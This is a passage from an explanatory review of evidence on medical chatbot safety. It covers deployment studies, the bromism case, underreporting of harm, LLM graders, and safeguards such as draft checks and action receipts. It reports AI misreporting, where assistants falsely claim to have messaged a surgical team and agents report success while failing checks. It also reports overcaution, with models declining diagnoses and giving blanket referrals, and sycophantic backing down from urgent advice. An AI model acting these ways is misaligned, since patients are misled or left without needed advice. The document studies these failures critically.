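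After each conversation, the supervisors also answered the patient's questions and corrected any mistakes they had noticed, which reduced the chance that an error would cause harm. All the patients had an appointment within days, and 98 attended. One of the other two could not have her video appointment because she was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow it. AMIE was not meant to check for this, but a booking assistant would need to.

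Blinded physicians compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with those of the patients' own clinicians. They found no significant difference in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so no one tried to follow them. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Still, the results suggest that a model can match doctors on diagnosis but be worse at proposing steps that suit the patient and the clinic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

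### Ten million calls, as counted by the company

Some companies report on far larger numbers of conversations. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Polaris, a system that Hippocratic AI uses to phone patients about matters such as medicines, test preparation and chronic illness. All the figures come from the company, which reports more than ten million real patient calls and a clinical safety score of 99.9%, with errors in the remaining 0.1% and no harm from any of them.

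If the 0.1% applied to all ten million calls, about 10,000 calls would contain an error. The company gives the rates for minor harm, severe harm and death as 0.00%. It may well have found no harm at all, but a rate below 0.005%, or fewer than 500 calls in ten million, would also round to 0.00%.

The choice of denominator also makes some errors look rarer. Polaris made a mistake about whether to involve a human in 0.07% of connected calls. But it referred only 0.77% of calls to a human, so there was one such mistake for every 11 referrals. If all the mistakes were missed referrals, Polaris would have missed about 8% of the patients who needed a human. Some may instead have been needless referrals, in which case Polaris missed fewer patients.

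The company may also have difficulty learning of harm. Mukherjee and colleagues describe automated scoring of every call and retrospective reviews of transcripts, incident reports and cases passed to humans. These methods can catch a wrong dose spoken on a call, but are less likely to reveal that a patient became ill a week later because the call had not covered a warning sign. The company also tested the system with more than 6,500 US clinicians, far more scrutiny than most chatbots get. However, clinicians posing as patients know which facts matter, and real patients may not.

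### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known case of harm involving a chatbot's health advice is a poisoning that doctors described in August 2025 in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day, he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

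The patient had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide was once common in sedatives, but too much causes bromism, whose symptoms include paranoia, poor coordination and skin eruptions. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still stable without medication two weeks later.

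The laboratory result, the symptoms and the recovery are strong evidence that bromide caused the illness, but the evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker. The man told doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors add that this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. They never saw the conversation, and inferred from the dates that he had used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

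It is therefore unknown whether he mentioned food, and whether ChatGPT's replies included a question about what he wanted the substitute for or a warning that he ignored. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. If the man received a similar answer, it was incomplete but not false, because bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses. But replies vary with the wording and with earlier messages, so the doctors' test shows only that such an answer was possible.

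Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Ruani (2025), in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, writes that the man asked for a substitute for sodium chloride and received a recommendation for sodium bromide, but the original report documents neither the question nor a recommendation. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

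A case report can establish that something is possible and describe how it may have happened, but it can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also can't show what this man would have done without ChatGPT. He had studied nutrition, was already following an extremely restrictive diet and had designed the experiment himself, so he might have found bromide through a search engine. A record of the conversation would have helped show whether ChatGPT suggested the idea or only confirmed it.

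*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT and delayed getting treatment. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. Such delays are probably a more typical danger than bromide poisoning, since many people ask chatbots about symptoms and few try to eliminate chloride from their diet.

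### Why harm from omissions goes unreported

Bromism was easy to connect to an unusual cause because it is rare, a blood test confirms it, and doctors had to ask how a man in 2025 had swallowed so much bromide. Suppose the woman who takes apixaban has a stroke on Sunday because the assistant never told her that slurred speech was an emergency. Her doctors would see a woman with an irregular heartbeat who had stopped her blood thinner before a procedure. That is a familiar explanation for a stroke, so they would have no reason to ask whether an assistant had left out a warning.

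Patients harmed by a chatbot's advice might not mention the chat, and they often don't notice that an answer is harmful. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful, but patients rated these as just as useful and empathetic as the others. A man with bromism first told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements, and he mentioned ChatGPT only as he improved. Patients who die or lose the ability to speak can't tell anyone about the chat.

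An example with invented numbers shows how few cases can end up being published. Suppose omissions by chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people in a year. One in five tells a doctor about the chatbot, one in ten of those can still show the conversation, and one in 50 of the doctors who see it publishes a report. The expected number of reports is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.4 a year. The same number of injuries would produce many more reports if the chatbots had recommended a recognisable poison.

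The shortage of case reports is therefore poor evidence that omissions are harmless, but it isn't evidence of widespread harm either, since a very low rate of injury would also produce few reports. Striking cases also attract attention out of proportion to their frequency, so we can't tell from published reports which kinds of error do the most damage.

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects after a drug goes on sale, partly solves this problem for medicines. Ruani and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella both note that health advice from chatbots has no comparable system. A system that relied on voluntary reports would still miss most omissions, because people would report a chatbot only if they suspected it. Researchers could instead ask everyone admitted with a stroke, and similar people who had not had one, whether they had recently asked a chatbot about their health. They could then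 request permission to read the conversations. If missing warnings were more common among those who had delayed seeking care, that would link omissions to harm without relying on patients to notice them.

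## How well automatic graders find these errors

Routine checks of conversations could find missing warnings before anyone is harmed, but clinicians can't read every answer. Hartford therefore planned to use an AI reviewer as well, and many researchers use one language model to grade another. These graders are cheap and fast, but they may overlook the same things the model they grade left out. When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate grader raises mostly false alarms.

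### How a grader works

A grader is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. It receives the patient's question, the answer and a rubric, and returns a verdict with its reasons. The rubric may be a single question, such as whether the answer omits anything it shouldn't, a scale of potential harm, or a checklist for that case. For the woman who missed her apixaban tablet, a checklist might require the answer to tell her to take one tablet now, skip the next five doses and call 999 if her face droops.

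To validate a grader, researchers ask clinicians to judge the same answers without seeing its verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes.

Simple agreement with clinicians can be misleading when errors are rare. If 1% of answers are faulty, a grader that passes every answer agrees with clinicians 99% of the time but never finds an error. Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance), so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The grader that passes every answer has a kappa of 0, which means its agreement with clinicians is no better than chance.

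Published results vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, but reliability depended on the task, the rubric and the model. The grader in the German rheumatology study agreed only weakly with a specialist. Many researchers also do little to validate their graders. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies, of which 13 involved no human experts and the other 36 had a median of three. None of the 49 assessed whether the grader took the patient's circumstances into account, and a grader can't recognise most mismatches without them.

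### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them are faulty. A grader with 85% sensitivity catches 85 and misses 15. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound answers. Only 85 of the 580 answers it flags are faulty, or about one in seven. It grades 94.9% of the answers correctly, while a grader that passed every answer would get 99% right, and its kappa is only 0.24. If just ten of the 10,000 answers were faulty, about one in 60 flagged answers would be faulty.

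The grader is still useful. At five minutes per answer, a clinician could read the 580 flagged answers in about 48 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But a clinician who finds nothing wrong with six out of seven flagged answers may start to skim.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the table, a second grader with the same sensitivity and specificity reads only the flagged answers, and an answer stays flagged only if the second grader also flags it.

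| | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| Two graders with independent mistakes | 72 | 25 | 74% |
| Second grader repeats half of the first's false alarms | 72 | 248 | 23% |

The last row is probably more realistic for two graders that learned from similar text. A second check of flagged answers can't recover the 15 errors the first grader missed, and here it misses 13 more. Clinicians could read a random sample of the answers the first grader passed, but only about one in 630 of those is faulty, so a sample of 300 would have a 62% chance of containing no errors.

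Real graders can raise far more false alarms than this. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, used GPT-5.4-nano to find answers that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information. It flagged 44% of a sample of 120 answers, but at least two of the three physicians reviewing them judged only 6.7% unsafe. In another sample, it caught all six answers that the physicians judged unsafe, but its specificity was only 55%. At that specificity, it would raise 4,455 false alarms in the example of 10,000 answers, and about one alarm in 46 would be correct.

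The choice of grader also changed the main result of Afrasyab's study, which tested whether a prompt about missing evidence made models less overconfident. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded them, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. Across all the answers that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 that Sonnet passed, while Sonnet flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano passed. Physicians reviewed some of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and agreed with Sonnet's grade on all 46 they could judge. Sonnet may still have missed other unsafe answers, but the study could not reliably estimate how often, because the sample used to measure sensitivity included only one unsafe answer that Sonnet had graded.

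### Omissions the grader never notices

Automatic graders, like human ones, have trouble spotting omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic graders with clinicians on two sets of answers to patients' questions. The first set, MedExpert, has 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked omissions in this set, and 34% of the answers lacked something of at least moderate importance. The second set was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. The graders were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training. Each used three rubrics: a three-point scale, a five-point scale of potential harm and a checklist for each question.

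The researchers used AUC to measure how well each grader separated complete from incomplete answers. AUC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians who used the graders' scores to choose which answers to read would still have had to read 90–92% of them to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

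Giving the graders worked examples mostly made them flag more answers. On HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini using the three-point scale caught 57% of incomplete answers with examples, up from 39% without them, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. A developer who looked only at the share of errors caught would have thought the grader had improved.

Even when a grader and a clinician both marked an answer as incomplete, they often flagged different omissions. The grader identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of these cases, some of them in 45.2% and none in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, but the grader listed missing advice about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both points may be worth including, but a system that revised the answer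 using only the grader's reasons would leave out the clinician's warning.

DeLucia and colleagues sorted the cases with opposite verdicts into nine types. The percentages below are shares of each kind of mistake, and they vary with the rubric.

| Grader's mistake | Reason |
|---|---|
| Flags an answer the clinician considers complete | Treats a minor gap as important (50–81%) |
| | Expects specialist detail that a patient doesn't need |
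| | Wants emergency warnings for a question that isn't urgent |
| | Misunderstands the question or the rubric |
| Passes an answer the clinician considers incomplete | Never notices the omission (49–77%) |
| | Notices the omission but treats it as minor |
| | Notices the gap but considers vague advice sufficient |
| | Accepts "see your doctor" in place of specific advice |
| | Omits a point whose importance is debatable (under 0.1%) |

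If the answer about apixaban lacks the stroke warning, a grader might still pass it by missing the omission, treating the warning as optional, or accepting "contact your clinic with any concerns" as a substitute. Worked examples made graders less likely to miss an omission entirely but more likely to underestimate its importance.

These results have several weaknesses. GPT-5 Mini, one of the graders, also compared the reasons and sorted the disagreements. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decided which answers met the physicians' criteria, so the reference came partly from a model. None of the three graders is a leading model today, and a stronger one might do better, although OpenBioLLM's medical training did not help it.

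### When the rubric names the omission

Graders can do much better when the rubric specifies what to look for. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Models playing ten users held 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, producing 1,350 ratings. The clinicians and the automatic graders used the same 30-item form, which covers specific behaviours such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts and giving the details of a crisis service.

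The clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, the main grader, scored 0.81 against the rating most clinicians chose. The most common serious fault was the chatbot's failure to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, which clinicians found in 53% of their ratings of that aspect and GPT-4o in 50%. GPT-4o was worse at spotting when a chatbot diagnosed the user with a specific condition. Clinicians reported this in 10% of ratings and GPT-4o in 1%.

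GPT-4o underestimated the risk in 61 of 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, or 4.5%. But it could only have done so in the 322 comparisons where the clinician gave the most serious rating, "high potential for harm", and it underestimated the risk in about 19% of those. Measured against the majority rating, the four graders in the study caught 77–85% of the serious faults.

The published counts also imply that GPT-4o's specificity for serious faults was at least 95%, close to the figure in the example of 10,000 answers. More than eight in ten of its alarms were correct, because nearly a quarter of the majority ratings were serious. If only 1% had been serious, between one in seven and one in four of its alarms would have been correct. A service therefore can't assume that a grader's alarms will be as reliable in ordinary use as in a test with so many serious cases.

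Bentley and colleagues ran each grader five times on the same conversations, and agreement between its runs was between 0.92 and 0.98. This consistency is useful for comparing chatbots, but it makes rerunning the same grader a poor second check. Agreement between different graders was lower, at 0.73–0.87, so a different model is more likely to find errors the first one missed.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company where the study's lead author also works, and had trained together on the form. Clinicians elsewhere might agree with each other less. The test also covers only one well-studied danger, for which experts can list the necessary steps in advance. Nobody has a similar list for every combination of illness, medicine and upcoming procedure.

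### What a grader must be given

Even with a good rubric, a grader needs the facts to apply it. The table shows what a grader would need to catch each error in the apixaban case.

| Error | What the grader needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy nonalignment | The current policy and the service it applies to | The clinic's letter, which tells her to omit five doses instead of stopping 48 hours before |
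| Incomplete answer | The patient's record, the whole conversation and a list of necessary points | Her irregular heart rhythm, which makes the stroke warning necessary |
| Infeasible action: a step she can't take | The real list of services, with opening hours, and her circumstances | The clinic's closing time, which shows that she can't ring at 9 pm |
| Infeasible action: a false report | A log of executed actions | The absence of any message to the surgical team |

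Clinicians' past replies can partly replace a written policy. When Chen and colleagues gave their Stanford grader similar replies from clinicians, it matched 58% of a physician's specific error labels, up from 29%, and 44% of its own labels were correct, up from 23%. Its specificity was about 97% or higher with or without the replies, but only because the calculation counted as a correct negative every possible error that neither the grader nor the physician had reported. The grader still did poorly on errors involving clinic workflow.

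As in the simulated clinic, a grader can use a log to detect false reports without medical judgement. The log can also help it find faults in tasks that appear successful. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that act for patients by contacting the responsible organisations and sending them information. It uses fixed rules to check the result, the agent's permissions, the evidence and any prohibited actions. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes in 81.6% of runs but passed every check in only 52.5%. A grader that checked only outcomes would have missed the difference. The jury in PatientAgentBench also had the log, and its marks were usually within a point of clinicians' marks.

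### When the reference is wrong

All of these calculations treat the clinicians' verdict as correct. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested that assumption with chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked each answer section by section for factual errors, and GPT-5 then checked the same text. Where the reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and professional fact-checkers examined the section and the earlier comments.

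Individually, the first reviewers found only about 20% of the errors in the final reference. GPT-5 found 71% when medical experts made the final decisions and 80% when fact-checkers did. The medical experts confirmed 87% of the errors that first reviewers reported. A lone reviewer who reports an error may therefore be right, but a majority vote would discard the report.

The share of GPT-5's alarms that counted as correct depended heavily on the reference. The first reviewers agreed unanimously on an error in only six sections. Among all the sections where they agreed, 2% of GPT-5's alarms matched an error they had reported. After the second review, 90% of its alarms counted as correct. The grader in the example of 10,000 answers could be misjudged in the same way. If clinicians recognised only 20 of every 100 errors, 68 of its 85 correct alarms would look false.

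GPT-5 had some advantages in this comparison. Its alarms helped determine which sections went to the second review, and a persuasive comment could have influenced the final decision. New runs whose alarms had not gone to review scored lower, but they still found far more errors than a typical first reviewer.

Cecil and Freedman also re-examined part of MedExpert. Experts confirmed 78% of the possible errors GPT-5 found in sections the original clinicians had left unmarked. Some of these were outside MedExpert's original purpose, such as errors in classifying cheeses that are safe in pregnancy. DeLucia and colleagues used the same dataset, so some of what they counted as false alarms by their graders may have been real omissions. But the re-examination mainly concerned factual errors, so it can't show how many omissions the clinicians overlooked.

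A second expert review can leave some cases unsettled. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05, a figure that is hard to interpret because they considered nearly all the sections faulty. Li and colleagues' review of graders cites MedHELM, a test in which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 versus 0.43). If experts disagree this much, a grader can't agree with them much more than they agree with each other, and low agreement doesn't prove that the grader is worse than a clinician.

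This is a good reason to doubt small differences between graders, but not all errors are a matter of opinion. In one of Afrasyab's samples, two physicians agreed on 97% of the answers they could judge. He excluded the third physician's ratings for that sample because they looked unreliable. This physician had called 88% of the answers unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier sample, and had given almost identical reasons for 79 of 90. Some disagreement therefore comes from careless reviewing, which a second reviewer can correct. Experts may reasonably disagree about which warnings an answer needs, but they can check the log to see whether the assistant sent a message.

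An automatic grader and clinicians can agree closely and still be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a grader from the same family as the model it grades may share its gaps in knowledge. If the clinicians overlook the same omission, their verdict will match the grader's, and both will be wrong. Researchers can partly test for this by removing necessary information from otherwise good answers, because they then know the correct verdict in advance.

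### From a mistake to a repeatable test

Once reviewers have confirmed a mistake, developers can use it to test every later version of a model. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, automated much of the work of building such tests. They simulated conversations between patients and doctors and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find mistakes. In one conversation, the patient was already taking ibuprofen. The model playing the doctor proposed an antidepressant of a type that can cause gut bleeding when taken with ibuprofen, and wrote that there were no major interactions. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each mistake into a single question containing the relevant details, then checked whether GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake when answering it. If neither did, Gemini 2.5 Flash could write a harder version.

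The process produced 7,010 mistakes, and at least one of the two models repeated 3,390 of them (48%). The rate was 74% for patient safety and triage and 3% for lifestyle advice. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the repeated mistakes and confirmed 215, four of which were duplicates. If the same proportion held for the rest, more than a quarter of the full set would fail expert review, so developers shouldn't rely on the automatic version alone.

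On the confirmed questions, GPT-5.2 did best of 12 models, with 53% correct, and Mistral Large did worst, with 13%. These scores don't estimate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed.

A single-question test can't reproduce some mistakes. To repeat the apixaban case, a test would need the woman's record, the clinic's letter, a clock set to 9 pm on a Friday and a mock messaging system with a log. Developers would also have to run it many times. By the rule of three, about 60 runs without the model falsely claiming to have contacted the surgical team would rule out a rate of 5% or higher.

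Each test also needs a companion case in which the cautious response would be wrong, such as the same missed tablet with no procedure ahead, because making models more cautious can also make them less accurate. Afrasyab's prompt made models less overconfident, but when they had all the information they needed, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80% to 50%. The drop was two percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often declined to give a diagnosis. Another model graded these diagnoses, and clinicians did not check its grades.

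A collection of past mistakes includes only those somebody noticed. If Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't flag a missing stroke warning as a mistake, Proniakin and colleagues' process would never turn it into a test. Clinicians would have to write some tests based on the warnings and questions each kind of patient needs, rather than on errors graders have already found.

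## Checks between the model and the patient

Testing before release can remove many faults, but some will remain, so a service also needs ways to stop faulty answers during a conversation. The table lists the possible checks in the order an answer would pass through them.

| Check | Main target | For the woman who missed her apixaban tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | Incomplete answers | Ask which blood thinner she takes and what her clinic told her |
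| Retrieving the current rule | Policy nonalignment | Find the letter telling her to omit five doses |
| Checking the draft | All three errors | Notice that the stroke warning is missing |
| Confirming actions | False reports | Block "I have let the surgical team know" unless a message has gone out |
| Passing the case to a person | Anything the model can't settle | Connect her to a clinician working on Friday night |
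| Sampling conversations later | Errors that got through | Too late for her, but it may protect the next patient |

PatientGPT, Hartford HealthCare's assistant, has most of these checks in some form.

### Asking before answering

In early testing, patients asked PatientGPT about their own symptoms roughly a third of the time, according to Palmer. The chatbot follows fixed flowcharts in these conversations, so whether it asks a question that clinicians consider essential doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the flowcharts start only when the software detects that a patient is describing symptoms. A woman asking about a missed tablet has no symptoms to describe, so she might get a free-form answer instead.

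Patients can also talk a chatbot out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medically trained model, over more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. All tended to back down when a patient played down a symptom without adding new information. In the version for Kenya, the chatbot initially kept to its urgent advice in only two of nine scenarios. Explicit instructions helped but weren't enough, because some failures came from the software that routed messages around the model. After further changes, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept to their urgent advice in all nine, though nine successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

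A simpler measure is to add a caution to the model's instructions. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave chatbots fictional cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. Chatbots routinely explained the invented term as if it were real. A one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half.

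The study is about false details in a question, but a mismatch often starts with an account that is true but incomplete. Everything the woman wrote about her tablet was accurate. A prompt that warns about missing facts would suit her case better, but when Afrasyab tested one like this, models also became less accurate on cases where they had all the information they needed.

### Finding the current rule

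Wind and colleagues' study of 34 models, published in May 2026, shows how much the right information can help. Each model answered the same 200 radiology questions under six conditions.

| What the models received | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
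| Articles from a simple lookup | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% |

The clinicians knew the correct option when they wrote the explanations, so Wind and colleagues treat the 2.6% as a limit that no one should expect a working service to reach. The simple lookup achieved about a quarter of that reduction. A single distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third but barely changed accuracy.

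These were multiple-choice questions for radiologists, but they suggest a hypothesis about clinics. A letter telling this patient to omit five doses contains the answer, as the clinician's explanation did, whereas a folder of policies for every procedure is more like the lookup. A clinic might therefore gain more by linking each patient to the one instruction that applies than by giving the model a larger library.

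### Checking the draft

A check has to run late enough to cover what the patient will read. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a record-search tool for clinicians that is supposed to support every answer with evidence. The software checked for that evidence only once, before Scout wrote its final answer. During testing in May 2026, the developers found that a search could fail partway, leaving Scout to answer without evidence. They moved the check to the last moment before the answer and added two tests that run before every release.

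Pennic reports in *Hartford HealthCare and K Health Launch PatientGPT* (2026) that other AI agents compare PatientGPT's replies with clinical guidelines before the patient sees them. Hartford HealthCare's launch announcement also describes review agents but doesn't specify when they act. K Health's founder described to Palmer an agent that reviews every conversation around the clock, which sounds more like monitoring. Only a check before the reply is released can protect the patient in that conversation. None of these accounts gives the share of errors the agents catch. What they can catch also depends on the guidance they receive. An agent given only general guidelines would not detect that "stop 48 hours before" conflicts with the clinic's letter.

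Some evidence supports the general method. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots* tested a system that revises or blocks any draft above a set level of risk. It produced fewer unsafe and hallucinated answers than strong baseline models, including GPT-4o-mini. The tests covered hallucinations and questions designed to provoke unsafe advice, so they provide little evidence on whether the system would catch a sensible-looking answer that breaks one clinic's rule.

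A second model may also share the first one's mistakes, as it probably would on the radiology questions that most or nearly all of the 34 models got wrong. Wind and colleagues also combined models in threes and took the majority answer. The trio of Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 got 26 of the 200 questions wrong when it used the simple lookup. On 18 of those, all three models chose the same wrong option, so a service that investigated only disagreements would have missed these errors.

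Low confidence is also a weak warning of error. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Without reference material, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

A checker that has information the advising model lacked seems more promising than one that is merely a different model. For example, a checker with the clinic's letter can catch an error that both models would have made without the letter.

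Correcting some omissions hardly requires a second model. When the assistants that Vatanparvar and colleagues tested left out a crisis line, they had still recognised the patient's suicidal thoughts. Ordinary software could add the number whenever the model identifies such an emergency. The software would still need a reliable trigger, as the missing banners in ChatGPT Health showed.

### Confirming that something happened

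An assistant should tell a patient that it has contacted the surgical team only if the messaging system has returned a receipt. The safest design is for ordinary software, rather than the model, to write the confirmation from the receipt. A booking confirmation written this way would show the date in the booking system, so a patient with an appointment on July 3 would not be told it was on July 2.

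The evidence for this check is mostly indirect. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) sorted 107 pieces of feedback on an agent that works inside medical records. The most common theme, with 42 entries, was the agent's failure to produce a structured action for the patient's chart. These counts don't give an error rate, because they leave out uses that nobody commented on, but they show that failed actions are a practical problem in live systems. Clinicians could report these failures because they could see the chart, whereas a patient can't look in the surgical team's inbox.

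A receipt also proves only that the message was sent. If nobody opens the inbox until Monday, the woman still has to decide whether to take tonight's tablet. The confirmation should include when someone will read the message and what to do until then.

### Passing the case to a person

Hartford designed PatientGPT to involve a clinician when ambiguity or risk persists, or when the patient asks for one. Patients can go straight to HHC 24/7, the health system's virtual care service, so they can follow advice to talk to someone tonight even when their own clinic is closed. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the study that found missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health, told Palmer that such access makes a hospital's chatbot "structurally safer" than one with no direct route to an appointment. Little is known yet about whether such chatbots benefit patients.

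A chatbot can pass its errors on to the doctor who takes over from it. Atlantic Health in New Jersey launched its own PatientGPT in August, and its virtual doctors receive the symptom history from the chat so that patients don't have to repeat it, according to Pennic's *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (2026). If the chatbot never asked how a headache began, the history will lack that detail, and a doctor who assumes the history is complete may not ask. Doctors also miss some errors when they review AI text, as the planted errors in draft replies showed.

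### Does "see a doctor" help anyone decide?

The simplest way for a model to hand over a case is to tell the patient to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Two people rated the urgency of each question, and GPT-4o classified the strongest referral in each of the 908 answers. Of these answers, 97% included some form of advice to consult a professional.

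The model told patients to see a professional too often for the advice to help them much in judging their own situation. In 773 answers, it gave this advice outright, rather than only if symptoms persisted or worsened. Of these answers, 156 (20%) were to high-urgency questions, but such questions made up 18% of the whole set, so a patient could learn almost nothing from an outright referral about how urgent her problem was. By the published counts, at least 177 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions must also have contained an outright referral, although the raters thought online advice was enough for those patients at first.

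Referrals that stressed urgency were more informative, since only 15 of the 213 went to low-urgency patients. But the models didn't always give them when they should have. GPT-4o included one in at most 21 of its 40 answers to high-urgency questions. These counts depend on GPT-4o's classifications, which had only moderate to substantial agreement with doctors'. The study also did not check whether the rest of the advice was correct.

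Research is divided on whether disclaimers change behaviour. The study cites earlier work suggesting they have little effect, but also an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional. The wording may explain some of the difference. Patients can act on "call 999 if your speech slurs", whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer.

Even a specific warning can fail if the patient has to work out whether it already applies. In an example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient with known heart disease described occasional chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety and listed "new or severe chest pain" among the reasons to seek urgent care. Clinicians confirmed that this answer was a mistake. The model had enough information to apply the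 warning itself, but it left the patient to decide whether tightness counted as pain.

### What Hartford has measured

Hartford has released PatientGPT in stages, starting with a limited beta for adults in Connecticut and reducing clinicians' review as access widened. It also planned to study each batch of roughly 1,000 new conversations and report to its AI governance board.

Before the wider release, Hartford analysed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety and ran two studies under an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who leads Hartford's medical group, described this work in Cheney's *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (2026), which doesn't report how many faults the reviewers found. Even if they found no serious errors in the 200 interactions, the true rate could have been as high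 as 1.5% by the rule of three.

The two reported failure rates for high-risk scenarios both come from Hartford, which owns a stake in K Health, rather than from outside evaluators. The better-documented rate, 8.5%, comes from the preprint on deliberate attempts to make PatientGPT fail. The errors included treating urgent symptoms as less urgent, sending patients to the wrong level or place of care, and inventing clinical context. Palmer's account includes no rate for an earlier version, so it's unclear from the 8.5% how much the developers had improved the tool.

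The other figure is 5.9%, compared with about 52% for general models. The Gentle Light's *PatientGPT debuts at Hartford and may push health systems to improve care*, a brief second-hand summary, attributes it to an internal Hartford study. The two rates may come from different versions of the tool, different scenarios or different definitions of failure. They also may not differ meaningfully, since in two tests of 200 scenarios each they would amount to 17 failures and 12, a gap that chance could easily produce.

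Chance would not explain a gap between 5.9% and 52%, but the comparison is fair only if all the models faced the same scenarios and graders. The summary mentions "similar scenarios" and doesn't identify the general models. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, based on just two conditions. If Hartford took its 52% from that study, the two percentages come from different tests. Until Hartford publishes the scenarios and each model's results, the claim of nearly 90% fewer high-risk errors is weak evidence.

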